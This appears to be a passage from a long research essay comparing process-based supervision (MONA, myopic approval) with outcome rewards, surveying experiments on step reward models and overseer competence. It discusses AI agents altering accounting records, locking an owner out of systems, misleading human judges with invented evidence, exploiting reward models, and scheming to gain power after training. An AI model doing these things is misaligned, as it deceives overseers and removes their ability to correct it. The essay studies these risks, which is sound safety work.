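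Such an overseer would be a harder test of Shah's claim. Another of Ngo's readers argued that a dangerous policy needs many nearly independent approvals that all favor it. Suppose an agent needs ten approvals to gain control of the shop's money, and the owner wrongly grants each one with probability 0.1. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she grants all ten is one in ten billion. But if they all come from a single false belief, such as that the agent works better with more access, the chance is the probability that she holds that belief, which might be one in ten. Ngo replied that the approvals are not independent, because the supervisor judges every step by the same forecast.

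Shah thinks much of people's approval doesn't come from forecasts of outcomes. Most people reject killing one patient and using the organs to save five others, and he doubts they calculate the consequences first. Ratings based on rules against such acts would be harder to exploit through a mistaken forecast. But Ngo is interested in agents that invent new strategies, and few people have reliable rules for judging strategies that nobody has tried. Shah's claim looks sound for an overseer who gives low ratings to what she doesn't understand, but it is much weaker for one who trusts the agent because its unfamiliar ideas seem to have worked before.

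### What the agent comes to want

Ngo also distinguishes myopic training, which never credits a step with later rewards, from myopic thinking. If an overseer rates steps by their long-term effects, an agent that understands those effects will predict her ratings better. Myopic training can therefore still reward an agent for thinking far ahead.

The agent might also come to care about what it predicts. Suppose one version of the shop's agent wants high ratings, while another wants the shop to have many customers next year.

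| Step | Owner's rating | Customers expected next year |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the website | 8 | 1,200 |
| Raise all prices | 5 | 900 |
| Lock the owner out of the ordering system | 1 | 1,500 |

If only the first two steps are available during training, both versions improve the website and earn the same rewards. The versions differ only when the third step becomes possible.

Byrnes thinks motives of the second kind will probably develop. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he argues that an agent will form expectations about the future because they help it predict the auditor's judgement. These expectations will tend to coincide with high scores, so the agent may come to value the futures themselves. He also expects learning to keep the first set of motives that predicts the rewards well enough, even if other motives would predict them equally well.

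Byrnes accepts that training would remove such motives when they lead the agent to give up a high rating now for a benefit later, because the agent would lose reward. But as long as caring about the future helps the agent satisfy its auditor, training strengthens it. In unfamiliar situations, caring about the future can conflict with satisfying the auditor, and a capable agent might succeed in taking control the first time it encountered such a situation, before a low rating could change its motives.

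Long private thinking adds to his concern. An agent that thinks for hours before proposing a step scores better if it plans ahead, invents strategies, understands its auditor and knows what it is unsure about. It would need the same skills to carry out a dangerous plan, even though it practiced them only in isolation.

Karnofsky agrees that an agent could acquire goals its trainers never intended, but he considers this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from training that directly reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that the problem never appears under process-based supervision, even if attempts to directly shape an AI's motives fail. In his comments on Byrnes's draft, he added that unintended goals that happen to correlate with high rewards may do less harm under process-based supervision than under outcome rewards.

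Byrnes would mostly share this optimism about an AI that learned almost everything by imitating human text and very little by reinforcement. He would expect it to plan only as people typically do and for typical human ends, which don't include overthrowing humanity. But his optimism would rest on the imitation, and he doubts that such an AI could transform the world. His worries also assume an AI designed like the human brain, and he warns that they may not apply to language models.

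Karnofsky's comparison seems reasonable, because outcome rewards can directly reinforce a successful grab for power, whereas myopic training does not reinforce it for succeeding. But far-sighted approval may itself encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. It concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals makes the motives for such scheming more likely, including when the training uses short episodes to produce long-term optimization. MONA appears to do this, since it treats each step as a separate episode and rewards the step's expected later usefulness.

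The MONA experiments can't settle whether agents develop such goals, because they measured the agents' behavior, not their goals. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues call the concern reasonable and credit Ngo for much of it. They don't think agents will necessarily develop such goals, and they hope different training methods will give developers more control over how an agent relates to its future selves.

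### What a designer can control

A designer has more control over the approval signal than over the other ways outcomes can return. She can require ratings before anyone sees a result, and she can exclude results the agent could have influenced from the data that trains human or automated raters. She can't exclude the overseer's forecasts in the same way, because an overseer who ignored consequences couldn't guide a long task. The designer can limit the influence of forecasts by asking the overseer how a step would help her finish the job herself, but the agent will then learn less.

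No reward can guarantee that an agent has particular motives, because agents that want different things can earn identical rewards. Byrnes would prefer to intervene directly in what an AI wants, using methods that look inside it. He sees no sign that process-based supervision makes this easier.

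## How competent the overseer must be

An overseer who approves steps in advance must be able to tell useful steps from useless or harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues worry that future AI systems will learn strategies that people don't understand well enough to evaluate safely. If people can't follow a plan, they can't tell from a high reward whether the plan is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the reward.

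Suppose the shop's agent can choose among 100,000 plans that the owner doesn't understand. Ten of them would really double her profit, and another 100 would double only the recorded figure. The agent tries one, and recorded profit doubles. The owner now knows that the plan is one of the 110, so the chance that her real profit has doubled is

$$\frac{10}{10+100} \approx 9\%$$

A more capable agent would find one of these plans faster but wouldn't improve the odds. She needs either a more accurate measure of profit or a better understanding of the plan. In chess, the measure is good enough because people can tell that a checkmate won the game without understanding it.

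In a 2018 interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a particular way and justifies it with an argument from physics that nobody can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large class of things the AI could do.

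Training an AI on the results of thousands of strange designs is also different from approving one as an experiment, which may waste an accelerator. The training reinforces whatever made the results look good, so the case for requiring means the overseer can understand is strongest where the agent could influence the evidence of its own success.

### Checking an answer and choosing a step

Overseers can often judge work they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take 23 trial divisions by prime numbers, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, if the shop's agent finds a supplier who sells tea for £2 a box, the owner can confirm the price with a phone call.

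If an agent reports that it has found the cheapest tea supplier, the overseer has to repeat most of its search to be sure. Claims that a plan has no hidden flaw, or that it is the best one available, are hard to check for the same reason. An overseer who wants to reward the best next step makes such a claim every time she rates a step.

In an essay on using AI for AI safety research, Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. Work that tries to raise a measurable score is the easiest. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but people have a fairly good record of judging it. Conceptual research is harder still, because people can do little to test it beyond thinking about it. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof.

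Experiments make research easier to judge because they produce results, but an overseer who gives approval in advance has to rate a proposed experiment before it has produced any. She can use the results of earlier steps to rate later ones, so rating is hardest when a project has just begun or changed direction.

Carlsmith also points out that people judge where work came from as well as the work itself. A reader who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Scientists often have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do good research, not just to impress them. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, and an agent trained on approval has been rewarded for impressing its overseer. The overseer therefore has to rely more on the proposal itself.

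### What the auditor doesn't know

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that the auditor's job is much harder than managing an employee who doesn't care about a project, because even that employee would like to avoid an awkward meeting next week. Byrnes compares the agent to someone who believes, whenever they write an email, that the world will end just before they send it. Their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right for the project, and they care only about this judgement. Such an agent cares about the email's effects only where the boss foresees them.

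In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask its bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper steel. The question might be excellent, but the auditor can't tell without knowing the design so far and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. She lacks that knowledge, which the agent has built up during the project.

The boss must do more than confirm that the agent's question about temperature is reasonable. If the agent could ask a thousand or a million similar questions and only this one would advance the project, then according to Byrnes she must be able to pick it out when she audits the agent, because the agent isn't trying to advance the project. If she would rate a question about the bolts' packaging just as highly, training gives the agent no reason to prefer the one about temperature. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than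 if the boss did it herself, unless she repeats much of the work in each audit.

This standard seems stricter than training requires, because training averages over many audits. Suppose an auditor compares a useful question with a useless one and prefers the useful one only 52% of the time. Over 10,000 audits, she prefers the useful question about 5,200 times, which is four standard deviations above an even split. Training can pick up this slight preference even though she is unreliable in any single case. Averaging helps only if similar situations recur and her errors don't favour a particular kind of useless question.

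In Byrnes's other example, an agent designing a laser sensor for cars writes that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can check whether she herself would be unsure, but the agent may have worked out the answer months ago from something else it read.

Training rewards requests for information that look useful to the auditor, which may not be the information the agent needs. The agent might claim to be unsure only because auditors like careful proposals. The auditor might also overlook information the agent needs, because what confuses the agent may seem obvious to the auditor.

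A needless $225 purchase does little harm, but a long project depends on many decisions about what to find out next, and a bad one can waste months of work. Byrnes notes that developers could reward honest reports of uncertainty if they could look inside the agent to see what it knows. Without such a method, this objection is harder to answer than the one about bolts, because the auditor can't solve the problem just by learning more engineering.

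### Longer audits and stronger overseers

One reply is to make the audits longer. An owner who audits only a few steps can spend far longer on each than the agent did. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps that take the agent an hour each, and the owner audits ten of them. If each audit takes 20 hours, the audits add 200 hours of work, or 20%.

This stops working if she has to redo the project up to the step she is auditing. If the ten steps are spread evenly, she would spend an average of about 500 hours on each, or 5,000 hours in total, five times as long as the project. Whether she can audit the work therefore depends largely on whether the agent can pass on what it has learned in a form that takes less time to check than to discover.

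The agent has an incentive to explain itself, since a clear explanation raises its rating. But Byrnes expects these explanations to grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation. Where auditors can't check a claim, he expects some explanations to become outright disinformation. Explanations are most useful when the auditor can test them, for example by asking for the calculation that shows why the tempering temperature matters.

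An AI assistant could help with the missing context by reading the project's full record, including every failed design, before advising the auditor on the bolts. Byrnes agrees that thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce the problem, but doesn't think they would remove it. He also worries that all his complaints about these audits may have good counter-arguments that he hasn't tried hard enough to find.

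Christiano's answer in the 2018 interview was amplification, in which several copies of the AI help the person judge it as it improves. The person eventually contributes very little, but if this works, the overseer always remains more competent than the agent being trained.

The plan works only if the copies are trustworthy and are better together than any one of them alone. If the first generation hides a flaw that the person can't detect, that generation can help approve a second one with the same flaw. Adding copies helps less if they all make the same mistakes, and this matters most when an agent searches many proposals for the one the copies rate highest.

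### Searching through a judge's mistakes

Suppose the owner rates each proposed tea order by how much profit she expects from it. Her ratings are right on average but contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $s$ = £20. Every order the agent proposes would actually earn £50, and the agent chooses the one with the highest rating.

| Orders compared | Average error of the highest rating | Profit she expects | Real profit |
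|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*s* | £81 | £50 |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | £100 | £50 |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | £115 | £50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9*s* | £147 | £50 |

Her judgement of any single order is as good in the last row as in the first. But by choosing the highest rating, the agent also chooses the largest error in its favour. For independent errors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_N$ of this kind and any positive number $t$,

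$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{t^2 s^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/s$ gives

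$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The average overrating therefore grows slowly. A search ten thousand times as wide, from 100 orders to a million, only about doubles it.

The table makes searching look pointless because it assumes that all orders are equally good. If their real profits also followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £20, half of the highest-rated order's apparent advantage would be real. The highest-rated of 100 orders would earn about £35 more than average, and the highest-rated of a million about £69 more. Both would earn less than the owner expected, but she would still gain from the wider search.

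Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains a trick that gets the highest rating and would bankrupt the shop. An agent that compares 100 random orders has about a 1% chance of finding such a trick, while one that compares a million is almost certain to find one. An overseer who very rarely makes serious mistakes can therefore be safe with a weak agent but unsafe with a strong one.

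A second opinion helps if its errors are different. Suppose 16 AI assistants rate each order and the owner uses their average. If each assistant has independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the error of the average falls to $s/4$, and the overrating among a million orders falls from 4.9*s* to 1.2*s*. But if the assistants are copies of one model and share 36% of the variance in their errors, the error of the average is

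$$s\sqrt{0.36 + \frac{0.64}{16}} \approx 0.63s$$

and the overrating is still about 3.1*s*. No number of extra copies could bring it below 2.9*s*.

A preference for work like its own would be an especially troublesome shared error in an AI that helps judge AI proposals. If an overseer relied on a copy of the agent, the copy might rate the agent's proposal as excellent only because it would have written something similar.

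### Aiming at the grade

These calculations assume that the agent proposes orders without regard to the owner's errors. An agent that understood her might look for those errors. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against building such agents. Turner calls an agent a *grader-optimizer* if its main aim is a high score from some evaluator.

Turner's example is an AI that should make diamonds. One version cares about diamonds and uses its own estimates to choose between plans. It rejects a plan to fool the part of itself that makes these estimates, because that plan wouldn't produce any diamonds. The other version, a grader-optimizer, aims for a high estimate, so it may look for weaknesses in the program that makes the estimate. Training would also have given it practice at influencing the grader, while the first version would have practised making diamonds. Turner counts approval-directed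 agents as grader-optimizers because they aim at an idealized person's approval.

Shah replied that both versions use a model's output to choose plans, and both depend on that model to detect when a plan would deceive it. A grader that can evaluate a plan carefully may detect that the plan would trick or replace it, and give the plan a low score. Shah therefore thought the disagreement was about how often graders miss such tricks.

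He also asked for a definition that would include approval-directed agents, exclude Turner's preferred design and show that only the first kind was likely to end in disaster. Turner offered several attempts but considered none sufficient.

Shah also asked how developers would give an agent the right values. Suppose they want a student who values hard work. Training might instead produce one who values difficult material, and who therefore enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. This student has learned the wrong value even without trying to fool a grader.

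Turner's distinction is about what the agent wants, which approval ratings don't determine. Shah seems right that neither kind of agent is safe by definition, but an agent that looks for its grader's weaknesses tests the grader much harder. Even with a one-step horizon, such an agent can use what it already knows about its overseer.

Current models may show something like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is a reviewer's impression, and we can't tell from it whether the model aims at the grade or has only learned habits that graders like.

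### Ratings before and after the consequences

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early demonstration that training a model can make a judge err more often. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer or program was correct.

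People accepted more of the models' answers after training, although the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned, without being told to mislead anyone, to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

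The judges had little time, so careful auditors would probably have done better. The models were also far less capable than current ones. The study remains useful because it distinguishes between higher ratings after training and better work, which are easy to confuse.

People might make fewer of these mistakes if they could see what an answer leads to. Liang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AI assistants that advised customers in simulated settings, such as a shop. Assistants trained on customers' immediate ratings learned to give advice that pleased customers at first but that they later had reason to regret. Assistants trained on ratings that customers gave after seeing a simulation of what would happen next helped people achieve their goals more often, and people were more satisfied with them.

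This result seems to contradict the advice to rate steps before anyone sees their consequences, but considering who can influence those consequences helps reconcile the two. In the table, a customer rates advice about kettles and the owner rates steps in running the shop.

| Step | Rating in advance | Rating after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the leaking kettle | 9 | 2 |
| Recommend a sound kettle | 7 | 8 |
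| Alter the accounting program | 4 | 9 |
| Check the shelves | 6 | 6 |

Hindsight corrects the rating in the kettle example, because the simulated kettle leaks regardless of what the agent said about it. But hindsight can also distort a rating, as it does in the accounts example, where the simulated books show the profit the agent invented. Finishing the task in a simulation is therefore one of the riskier of the six ways to produce approval.

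In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the consequences depended mainly on what the customer bought, and the assistant had little opportunity to tamper with them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people judge advice badly in advance, but they only weakly support using hindsight safely with an agent that will take many more steps. An overseer who gives up hindsight for safety has to accept some of the errors that hindsight would have corrected, or find another way to correct them.

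### How well people and models judge research in advance

Research is a demanding test for an overseer, because a proposal can take months to carry out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research before anyone has done the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

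When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers initially shared the preference 53% of the time, little more often than chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

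For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time, based on scores that often came from two different people, one for each proposal. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would typically give a score within about 5 points of 50%, so 60% is only narrowly better than chance. The other models' scores were all consistent with guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which is some evidence that slower audits are better.

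Each proposal answered a particular research question. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Eighteen pairs are very few, but an auditor who compares several possible next steps faces a similar choice, since all the steps respond to the same situation.

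Some models also gave different judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. In the worst case, the probability a model assigned to one proposal shifted by 25 percentage points.

A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. A real overseer could spend days on an important step, so these scores probably understate what careful judges can do. But they may overstate it in one respect, because the test left out pairs where the researchers were unsure or thought the proposals were nearly equal. The test also measures agreement among experts, who could all be wrong about which research would succeed.

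More capable models haven't clearly become better judges. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and decide what to try next, while a separate AI wrote the code. It compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the experts to reach the same score.

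The two tests measure different skills, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They still give an overseer reason for concern, because an agent may become good at finding what works by experiment long before any human or AI can predict which experiments are worth doing. By Sherburn's measure of computing power saved, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

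## What rewarding means costs in capability

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play at that stage. Commentators thought it might be a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would make the move. The stone turned out to be well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

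AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then played against itself with a reward for winning. Suppose a panel of professionals had instead rated each move before seeing how the game continued, and training had used only those ratings. A model that only imitated human experts would have played the fifth-line move about once in 10,000 such positions. If the panel had given it 4 out of 10 and a familiar move 8, training would have made the fifth-line move even rarer.

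A more patient panel might have done better, since professionals came to admire the move once they had studied it. The panel could also have used AlphaGo's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. But AlphaGo learned to make that estimate from the results of finished games, so outcomes would have determined the approval. This does no harm in Go, because the rules determine who has won and no move can falsify the score.

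### Recorded losses and real losses

Giving up Move 37 would have been a real loss, because in Go the recorded result is the result that matters. In the shop, the recorded result can differ from the one that matters. Suppose the owner approves only of listing the goods that are running low. An agent trained on recorded profit might instead find either of the other methods below. Profits are in thousands of pounds.

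| Method | Recorded profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| List the goods that are running low | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the accounting program | 3 | 0 |
| Follow a delivery schedule the owner can't understand | 2 | 2 |

If her approval keeps the agent from altering the accounts, recorded profit falls by 2 and real profit rises by 1. If it keeps the agent from using the schedule, both profits fall by 1. Someone looking only at the books would see a loss of capability in both cases. MONA's programming agent had the first kind of loss, doing worse on its own tests but better on the hidden ones.

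*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which step rewards do not reduce performance on the chosen outcome. Every action that leads to the highest total step reward must also lead to the best outcome. If the step rewards reverse the order by ranking a worse action above the best one, the agent learns the worse one. If the two tie, it may learn either. The panel's ratings of 8 and 4 would have been a reversal. The condition applies whether or not the outcome is worth having, so the owner's low rating for altering the accounts also counts as a reversal.

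### Two studies of mathematics

The first measurements came from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In a 2022 study, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on about 7,100 school word problems and tested it on 1,319 others. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people read 200 correctly answered solutions from each model to see how often the reasoning contained a mistake.

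The most outcome-based method showed the model five worked examples, let it attempt the training problems, and trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. The most process-based method trained the model to reproduce people's worked solutions. Other versions added a *reward model*, a second network that learned to score solutions either from whether the final answer was right or from people's judgements of each step. In every version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a vote or a reward model picked one.

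| Training | How it picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
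| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last two rows are the closest comparison between rewarding results and rewarding steps. They differ by about three wrong answers out of 1,319, so rewarding steps did not visibly reduce performance. It took more human work, because a person has to write several lines for a worked solution but only a few characters for a final answer.

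Training on final answers alone led to more bad reasoning in the model's solutions. In one solution, the model worked out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer. The exact rates are uncertain because the readers often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both readers had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one had to.

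The outcome reward model reduced these mistakes surprisingly well. Although it was trained only on final answers, its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with the correctness of the final answer (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model could recognize a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer, but they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

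*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) reported a clear advantage for step feedback. The OpenAI team used models based on GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. They trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

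For each of 500 test problems, the reward model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions written by a fixed model. It chose correctly 78.2% of the time, more often than either a reward model trained on final answers or a simple vote. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the vote.

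The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which they trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, using the large step model in place of human labellers. The models trained with step feedback still performed better. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to step labels showing where the first mistake is, whereas a wrong answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

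"Let's Verify Step by Step" concluded that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning that the method the paper described as safer also performed better. The paper added that it was unknown how far this result would extend to other domains.

The claim is narrower than it seems. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions, so 78.2% measures how well a judge picks from finished work, not what a model would learn if it were trained to score well with that judge. Uesato and colleagues did train the writer, but on short problems that people already knew how to solve, which left little room for a novel solution like Move 37. Labellers also saw a correct solution in the first study and the correct answer in the second, help that an overseer approving a new plan would lack.

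### When the model trains against the judge

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) why it had not used step reward models to train its reasoning model R1. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
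- A model trained against a learned judge will inevitably learn to exploit it, and retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the work.

DeepSeek found step reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. But it judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the computation. The company presented this as its own unsuccessful attempt, not as proof that the approach can't work.

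The company also wanted to avoid human demonstrations, because people's worked solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model learn, and copying them may keep a model from finding better ways to reason. It therefore trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without them and rewarded mainly correct final answers. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 high-school mathematics competition.

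DeepSeek's third objection applies to learned judges of results as well as learned judges of steps. For mathematics, DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, it relied on human examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred training steps. Comparisons between "outcome" and "process" rewards therefore often compare an exact check with a fallible model, and the exact check might produce better results even if rewarding steps does not itself reduce capability.

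Experiments have confirmed the worry about exploitation. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition problems, using only the scores of one of two publicly available step reward models. With the first, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never passed 4%.

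To find out what had earned the higher score, they had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems the untrained model averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, but the reworded solutions scored only 0.472. So

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain came from style.

The second reward model checks a solution for mistakes and gives it the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the language model was getting perfect scores but no correct answers. It had learned to reply to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

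Tiwari and colleagues used a small model on problems it could rarely solve, so raising the judge's score was much easier than improving. A model that can improve may do so at first. In *PAPO* (2026), training on process scores alone raised accuracy to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. The answers then grew longer, because the judge scored long ones higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the score kept rising to its maximum.

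DeepSeek's first objection, about what counts as a step, also mattered in practice. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one model that learned to write a single step and stop, and another that put its whole solution into one long step. If the model sets where its steps end, it also controls how much the judge evaluates at once.

Tiwari and colleagues turned the step scores into one score for the whole answer, so these failures are not evidence against a short horizon. But a short horizon wouldn't have prevented all of them. A judge that looks only for mistakes would also approve of the empty sentence as a first step. An overseer who asked how much the step helped would rate it low, which is one reason MONA uses ratings of expected usefulness. Even such a rating isn't enough when a model gives it, since the first reward model estimated the chance of success and still rewarded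 style.

### Using step scores when every attempt fails

Exact checks have a weakness of their own on hard problems. Many developers train language models by sampling a group of answers to each problem and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. When each answer succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $n$ contains both successes and failures with probability

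$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 is useful 34% of the time.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a step reward model only when all of the model's answers to a problem are wrong. If some are right and others wrong, training uses only the exact check. Before training, the paper's larger model got no correct answers on 41.7% of the problems in one standard set, and a full pass of ordinary training reduced this only to 39.3%.

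They compared several versions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in three of their six tests.

| Reward during training | School problems | Competition problems | AMC contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Step scores multiplied into one score | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Step scores credited to separate steps | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
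| Final answers; each step's own score if all fail | 70.9 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
| Final answers; scores of that step and all later ones if all fail | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

The collapse in the second row came largely from how training combined the scores, since crediting the scores to separate steps recovered most of the loss on school problems. The collapse also depended on the model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, multiplying the step scores lowered performance by less than a percentage point on four of the six tests and by at most about 3 points on any test.

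The improvements also shrank. Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 12% for the larger model, but most of it comes from one test where success rose from 6.7% to 10.0%. On three of the six tests, the gain was less than one percentage point.

The last two rows of the table are directly relevant to myopic training because they differ only in whether a step gets credit for the scores of later steps. Giving that credit led to better results on all three tests. But the judge in this experiment rated whether steps were correct, not whether they would help later. A good MONA overseer would consider both, so it might recover some of the difference.

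Step scores can still do damage in their limited role. *Tev* (2026) cites a finding that a badly matched progress reward can ruin an agent, because it becomes the whole objective whenever every attempt fails. The judge is also least reliable on the problems where every attempt fails. Agrawal and colleagues found that their reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on standard competition problems but much less well on harder ones.

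### Milestones taken from successful attempts

Agents that operate phones and computers face the same shortage of successes, and several groups now reward their progress. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on an Android phone. When an agent succeeds, a language model extracts a list of milestones from the record, such as opening a search box. Later attempts earn a reward for reaching the milestones in order.

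A failed attempt also gets credit for the share of milestones it reached, while a successful one gets extra credit only for the steps that reached a milestone. The reward for completing the task applies throughout training, but the milestones count for less over time. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's success rates on the phone tasks and on a second set of tasks it had not trained on.

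| Reward | Phone tasks | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Step scores from a model | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Outcome with milestones | 44.0% | 61.1% |

On the hardest phone tasks, outcome rewards lowered the agent's success rate from 14.3% to 9.5%, while milestones raised it to 19.0%. Those figures would match three, two and four successes out of 21 tasks, so they are weak evidence.

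Milestones can come to reward a method that nobody foresaw. If an agent discovers that searching is quicker than scrolling through a list, the language model rewrites the milestones, and later agents earn credit for searching without anyone having approved it in advance. For the same reason, milestones offer little protection against harmful shortcuts. If the shop's agent altered the accounts and the outcome check counted this as a success, the alteration could become a milestone. The method recovers capability by giving up advance approval, which the safety proposals depend on.

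### Long tasks in late 2026

The most recent comparison, *AttnSR* (November 2026), trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks done through text commands. The model completed 91.2% of new tasks when trained with an outcome reward alone and 97.1% when trained with added step rewards, which cut failures by about two thirds.

The method assigns those step rewards without an overseer. It traces which earlier steps the model drew on in writing its final response, then rewards them if the attempt went better than usual and penalizes them if it went worse. The outcome therefore determines whether a step counts as good, and the method only distributes the credit more precisely.

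*FLARE* (2026) does something similar for long programming tasks, and reports that step rewards improved reinforcement learning by a relative 9.19% on average across four benchmarks. It labels steps by tracing failed tests back to the step that caused the failure. It also inserts errors into successful attempts and reruns them to see which errors the agent can recover from. A small model is then trained to predict these labels from the task and the steps so far.

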